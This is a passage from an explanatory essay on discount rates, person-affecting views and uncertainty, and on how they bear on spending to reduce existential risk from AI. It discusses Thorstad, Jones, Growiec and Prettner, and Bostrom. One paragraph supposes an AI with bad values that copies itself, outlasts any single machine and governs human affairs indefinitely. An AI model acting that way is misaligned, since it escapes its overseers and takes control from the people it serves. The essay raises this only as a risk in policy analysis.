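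Mogensen's argument supports a discount for each generation, which Mogensen acknowledges is different from a discount for each year. With generations 30 years apart, a ρ of 1.5 percent means that children's welfare counts for 64 percent as much as their parents', and grandchildren's for 41 percent, which few parents would accept. Parfit also objected that a government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but may not ignore the foreigners whom its nuclear tests would kill. If building a dangerous AI system is more like running a nuclear test than like withholding aid, special obligations do little to excuse it.

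Beard and Kaczmarek also defend a positive ρ on grounds of fairness. They argue that later generations will probably be better off, so they should carry more of the burden of helping whoever is still badly off in their own time. This argument has some force for poverty but much less for extinction, because no richer generation would follow to put things right. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that favoring present welfare probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

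A more democratic defense is that governments should respect their citizens' time preference. Beckerman and Hepburn think extra concern for people close to us is likely to match public attitudes around the world, and officials who set ρ at zero may be imposing a philosopher's view on taxpayers. Parfit separated the democratic question of whether a government may overrule its voters from the moral question of whether those voters are right to discount other people's deaths. The fact that voters do discount them doesn't settle the moral question. A person who would rather have 100 dollars today than 130 next year also hasn't consented to anyone's death in 2100, and the people who will be alive then can't vote now.

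### How much would people have to give up?

Kenneth Arrow, building on work by his fellow economist Tjalling Koopmans, objected that a ρ near zero would require too much sacrifice from people now alive. Suppose an investment yields a small benefit every year forever. If the benefits are not discounted, they add up without limit, so the present generation should give up nearly everything to make the investment. Every later generation would face the same choice.

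The Ramsey formula makes the problem concrete. Suppose that whatever people save earns 4 percent a year and that saving is the only source of growth. If they save a share s of their income, the economy grows by s × 4 percent. At the best rate of saving, the social discount rate equals the return on capital, so

4% = ρ + η × s × 4%

With Stern's values (ρ = 0.1%, η = 1), the required saving rate s is 97.5 percent, compared with 31 percent with Nordhaus's values. Much of the difference is due to η. Keeping Stern's ρ but raising η to 2 halves the rate to 49 percent, because a higher η gives less weight to extra consumption for people who will be rich anyway. Technological progress lowers the rate further, since it makes later generations richer without anyone having to save.

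Arrow concluded that people may give their own interests some priority, and used a positive ρ to express this. Parfit thought a limit on sacrifice would express it better. A society can decide that no generation has to give up more than a certain share of its income, and still count a death in 2500 as much as a death today. The two approaches give different answers when protection is cheap. If sealing a waste dump properly costs very little and prevents a thousand deaths in 500 years, a limit on sacrifice would not justify leaving it unsealed, but discounting at 5 percent a year would give those deaths almost no weight.

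Greaves and colleagues take a similar view of duty. They argue that people must ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, because the stakes are high and the sacrifice is small, but not to fetch the child's football. They think reducing extinction risk is like saving the child. The comparison holds as long as the sacrifice stays small. With 100 trillion lives at stake, arithmetic alone would justify enormous spending to remove a tiny risk, so longtermists who reject pure time preference still need some limit of the kind Parfit proposed. James thinks people have a duty to pass on a thriving civilization regardless of such calculations or the discount rate, and should use market rates only to find the cheapest way to do it.

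### People who would never exist

Someone can reject pure time preference and still deny that extinction is much worse than the deaths it causes. On person-affecting views, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist aren't deprived of anything, so preventing them from existing wrongs no one. Schmidt and Barrett note that on some such views, extinction is morally neutral apart from its effects on people now alive.

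These views reverse Parfit's judgment about the two wars. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99 percent kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills only 80 million more. If the lost future doesn't count, those additional deaths are a small part of the harm. The disagreement is about whether the lost future counts at all, not when it would have occurred, so no choice of ρ can resolve it.

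Critics of person-affecting views usually point to miserable lives. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to live in agony, even though refraining would benefit no one who exists. Critics ask why, if possible suffering is a reason not to create someone, possible happiness isn't a reason to create someone. Defenders can answer that a suffering child would exist and have a complaint, while a happy child who is never conceived has none. That answer fits many people's feelings about having children, but it is harder to accept that nothing would be lost, beyond the deaths themselves, if the present generation were the last.

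Greaves and colleagues argue that people who hold person-affecting views should still be longtermists, because advanced AI could shape the lives of whoever exists later. A system with bad values could copy itself, outlast any particular machine and govern human affairs indefinitely. This is a reason to care about how AI systems are built, but it doesn't justify giving extinction as much weight as Parfit and Bostrom did. People who hold these views have a simpler reason to prevent a catastrophe within the next ten years, since nearly all the victims would be people who are already alive.

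## Does uncertainty justify spending little on AI risk?

Most longtermists reject pure time preference, but they accept discounting later welfare because it may never exist. Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent a year reflects only this possibility. It implies a 9.5 percent chance of extinction per century, so a benefit in a hundred years should count about 90 percent as much as the same benefit today.

A rate that low hardly reduces the weight given to a danger ten years away, but it removes nearly all the weight of anything millennia away. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay defending longtermism, notes that at Stern's hazard humanity has a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The essay finds the figure for a century plausible but the other two much too low. It argues that they are too low because a constant discount rate would be right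 only if people were sure of the hazard and sure that it would never change.

### Uncertainty about the rate

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the discount rate lowers the rate to use for distant dates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. The correct method is to average the weights that the two rates give a future benefit, rather than averaging the rates themselves to get 3 percent. For a benefit in ten years, the weights are 0.91 and 0.61, and their average is equivalent to a single rate of 2.8 percent. For a benefit in 200 years, the weights are 0.14 and 0.00006. The 5 percent case adds almost nothing to this average, so the equivalent single rate falls to 1.35 percent, close to the lower rate.

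An uncertain extinction hazard works the same way. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent equally credible should put humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years at 18 percent. At the average of the two hazards, 0.055 percent, the chance would be only 0.4 percent. Uncertainty about the hazard is therefore a reason to give the distant future more weight than the average hazard would suggest.

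### Thorstad's challenge

A high hazard also limits how much humanity gains by escaping extinction once, since another danger may soon follow. The philosopher David Thorstad turns this into an argument against longtermism in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human life is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

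That comes to four centuries' worth of welfare if r is 20 percent, and 999 if r is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Survival secures this century's v plus a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r, which adds up to v/r. The policy therefore gains

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving it gains the same amount of welfare whether it is high or low. When risk is high, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but the rescue is worth less because humanity will probably not last long afterward. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent gains half a century's worth of welfare, and so does cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. Per percentage point, prevention is less valuable when the risk is higher. Removing one point gains five years' worth of welfare if the risk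 is 20 percent and fifty years' worth if it is 2 percent.

Five years of the whole world's welfare is still an enormous benefit, and a government could justify spending a great deal on it. But it is tiny compared with the 10 million years of delay that Bostrom thought a one-point reduction was worth. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, and on these assumptions that claim is false. Expecting life to improve does little to support the claim while the risk stays high. If each century's value grew with the square of its number, so that the tenth was worth a hundred times as much as the first, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk would gain only 4.5 times the first century's value.

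Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary, because humanity has only recently acquired the means to destroy itself and the risk may fall sharply if it learns to control them. This reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of welfare, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the gain falls to 0.4 centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 percent per century, the gain is 1.6 centuries. Thorstad compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend to someone who faces the same daily chance all year. The first person should do a lot to survive the weekend, but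 the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. The usual reason for thinking it is high now is that technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful. Some longtermists hope that humanity will grow wiser or more united, but uniting the world would make protection at most twenty times as important to a government that already answers for 5 percent of the world's population, and less than seven times as important to India or China, which each have more than 15 percent. In a model by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies buy more safety until the risk approaches zero. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, while the technologies that worry longtermists most are dangerous however much people consume. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since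 a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer one toward it.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which is the most important possibility for this subject. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity may face the danger from superintelligent AI only once, whereas nuclear war remains possible every year that the weapons exist. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other dangers. The essay estimates a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which its author admits is a subjective judgment.

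Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the risk will drop to 0.01 percent per century after this one, and that otherwise it will stay at 20 percent forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about ten centuries of welfare, a hundred times the value in Thorstad's simple model. Nearly all of that value comes from the optimistic case, just as the lower rate dominates Weitzman's average. With a 0.5 percent chance of lasting safety, the figure would be about one century. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against someone who is sure the risk will stay high, but much weaker against someone who is unsure.

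### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

In "The Paradox of Doom", Growiec and Prettner argue that extinction risk discourages people from preventing it. In their model, a selfish person discounts the future for both their own risk of death and the risk of human extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore the risk of their own death, because their children will enjoy whatever they don't live to use. But extinction would kill the children too, so a family of constant size still discounts the future at a rate equal to the extinction hazard.

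The discount rate depends on the hazard people believe in, not the true one. Someone who raises their estimate of the hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent a year will give welfare thirty years from now a weight of 74 percent instead of 97 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that warnings about extinction may backfire by making people less willing to invest in the future. They derive this from theory and don't test whether frightened people become more impatient.

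The chance that humanity won't survive is a reason to spend less on a sea wall, which is useless if nobody is left behind it. Growiec and Prettner concede an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk itself, but AI safety work is supposed to do that. Similarly, a patient with a dangerous disease may stop saving for retirement but still pay a fortune for surgery, because the surgery could improve their chance of survival.

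The scope of the exception depends on how long the protection lasts and whether people have other reasons to be impatient. The table uses their model to show how many years' worth of welfare people gain from halving the hazard, assuming welfare is the same every year.

| Measure | Gain if people believe the hazard is 0.1% a year | Gain if they believe it is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Halve it this year only, ρ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
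| Halve it this year only, ρ = 1% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Halve it forever, ρ = 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Halve it forever, ρ = 1% | 4.4 | 16.8 |

The paradox appears only in the third row, where people have no pure time preference and the measure works forever. In the first row, the hazard cancels out, as it does in Thorstad's model. When people also discount at 1 percent for reasons other than the hazard, a higher hazard gives them more reason to act, because they already gave much of the distant future little weight and the extra discounting removes less value. Since most people are impatient for such reasons, fear of extinction should usually strengthen their support for a measure they expect to work soon. It could still weaken their support for research that will protect nobody for decades, and it gives them no reason to support a measure they think is useless.

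### What discounting does to the budget

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what a government should spend if it cares only about people now alive and there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. US agencies value a statistical life at about 10 million dollars, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

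Jones also gives an approximation that shows where discounting enters:

spending as a share of GDP ≈ (removable risk × discounted value of life) − 1/(effectiveness × years).

The average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. About three-quarters of that, or 135 years' worth, will be left when the danger arrives in ten years, and discounting at 1 percent reduces it to 122. Multiplying by the removable risk of 0.5 percent gives the first term, 0.61. Subtracting the second term, 1/(0.5 × 10) or 0.20, gives an answer of about 0.41 of GDP. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the 122 becomes 81, the first term falls to 0.40, and the answer falls to 0.20.

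The approximation therefore halves but stays well above zero. It overstates the best level of spending because it ignores diminishing returns and the growing hardship of giving up more consumption. The result of Jones's full equation falls by less, from 15.8 to 11.4 percent of GDP. Both calculations hold the value of life fixed. Someone who discounts at 5 percent might value their last thirty years about 40 percent less than someone who discounts at 1 percent. Adjusting for this as well lowers the best level of spending to about 6 percent of GDP.

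The result depends even more on how well the spending works. Apart from the 5 percent case, the figures below are Jones's own.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 11.4% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
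| Future people, as many as now live, also count | 29.5% |

If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, the government should spend nothing. Discounting alone would justify spending nothing only at rates above about 14 percent a year, if the value of life stays fixed. People show discount rates of 33 percent in experiments with money, which would be high enough, but governments use far lower rates.

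Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Both results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the second doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. The value of life is another weak point. Economists usually estimate it from what people pay to avoid risks of around one in 10,000, but people couldn't afford to pay at the same rate to avoid much larger risks.

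A more conventional case for government spending also holds after discounting. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than 400 billion dollars. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious 7 million dollars each, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Even if all the costs come first and all the benefits come ten years later, the benefits discounted at 7 percent a year are worth 646 billion dollars, about 80 percent of it for people already alive.

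The program would pass the test at any discount rate up to about 12 percent. At 7 percent, it would fail if it reduced the risk by 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.1, and the evidence for 0.1 is thin. Shulman and Thornley support that figure mainly by asking readers to imagine a thousand possible versions of the world and consider whether the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They allot at most 10 billion dollars of the program to AI, so its success wouldn't depend mainly on AI safety. But at their 7 percent rate, spending 10 billion dollars on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

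How much the discount rate matters also depends on when the danger comes. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what share of its consumption a society would give up every year to be certain of avoiding extinction. Their calculation assumes that AI would otherwise make the economy grow by 30 percent a year.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | To avoid certain extinction in 100 years | To avoid a 10% chance of extinction now |
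|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 3% | 92% | 87% |
| 5% | 27% | 81% |

Raising ρ from 3 to 5 percent greatly reduces what people would pay to avoid extinction in a century, but barely changes what they would pay to avoid an immediate risk. The shares of consumption they would give up are far too high to use as budgets, because they measure the value of perfect safety. Jones's results show how much less a government should spend when safety measures work imperfectly. The shares also apply to a very rich society, which could give up seven-eighths of its consumption and return to its old level in about seven years at that rate of growth.

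Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about 50 million dollars on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since then, but one percent of American GDP is about 280 billion dollars, and even a hundred times the 2020 spending would be less than a fiftieth of that. A government can justify spending so little if it thinks the risk is minute or that more money wouldn't help, but a discount rate of 5 or 7 percent is far too low to justify it.

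### Impatience for the benefits

Discounting may also affect how fast a society should build AI, since AI could bring great wealth and longer lives. In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for economic growth of 10 percent a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worthwhile if AI also lowered death rates. Whether impatient people should accept more risk to get these benefits sooner depends on whether the danger or the benefits come first.

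Growiec and Prettner compare immediate and eventual extinction, again with growth of 30 percent. A society with a ρ of 1 percent would accept up to a 69 percent risk of immediate extinction. One with a ρ of 5 percent would accept only 34 percent, because most of the extra wealth arrives later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the more patient society would build it only if it could expect at least 85 good years first, while the less patient one would require only 30. These figures are for an η of 1, at which great wealth keeps adding to welfare. At an η of 1.5, which they consider more realistic, neither society would accept even a 0.3 percent risk of immediate extinction.

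Bostrom (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026) considers only people now alive and supposes that superintelligence could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching it immediately would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. Adding a 3 percent discount rate lowers that threshold to about 44 percent, because discounting removes most of the value of the extra centuries but leaves most of the value of the years people could lose soon.

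If people can wait for safer systems, discounting usually makes it worth waiting longer. Bostrom finds that discounting favors an earlier launch only if life afterward would be much better as well as longer, because delay then postpones the improvement. In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best course is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years to make it safer before using it widely. That schedule doesn't take future generations into account, who would lose everything if the launch went wrong but little from a longer pause.
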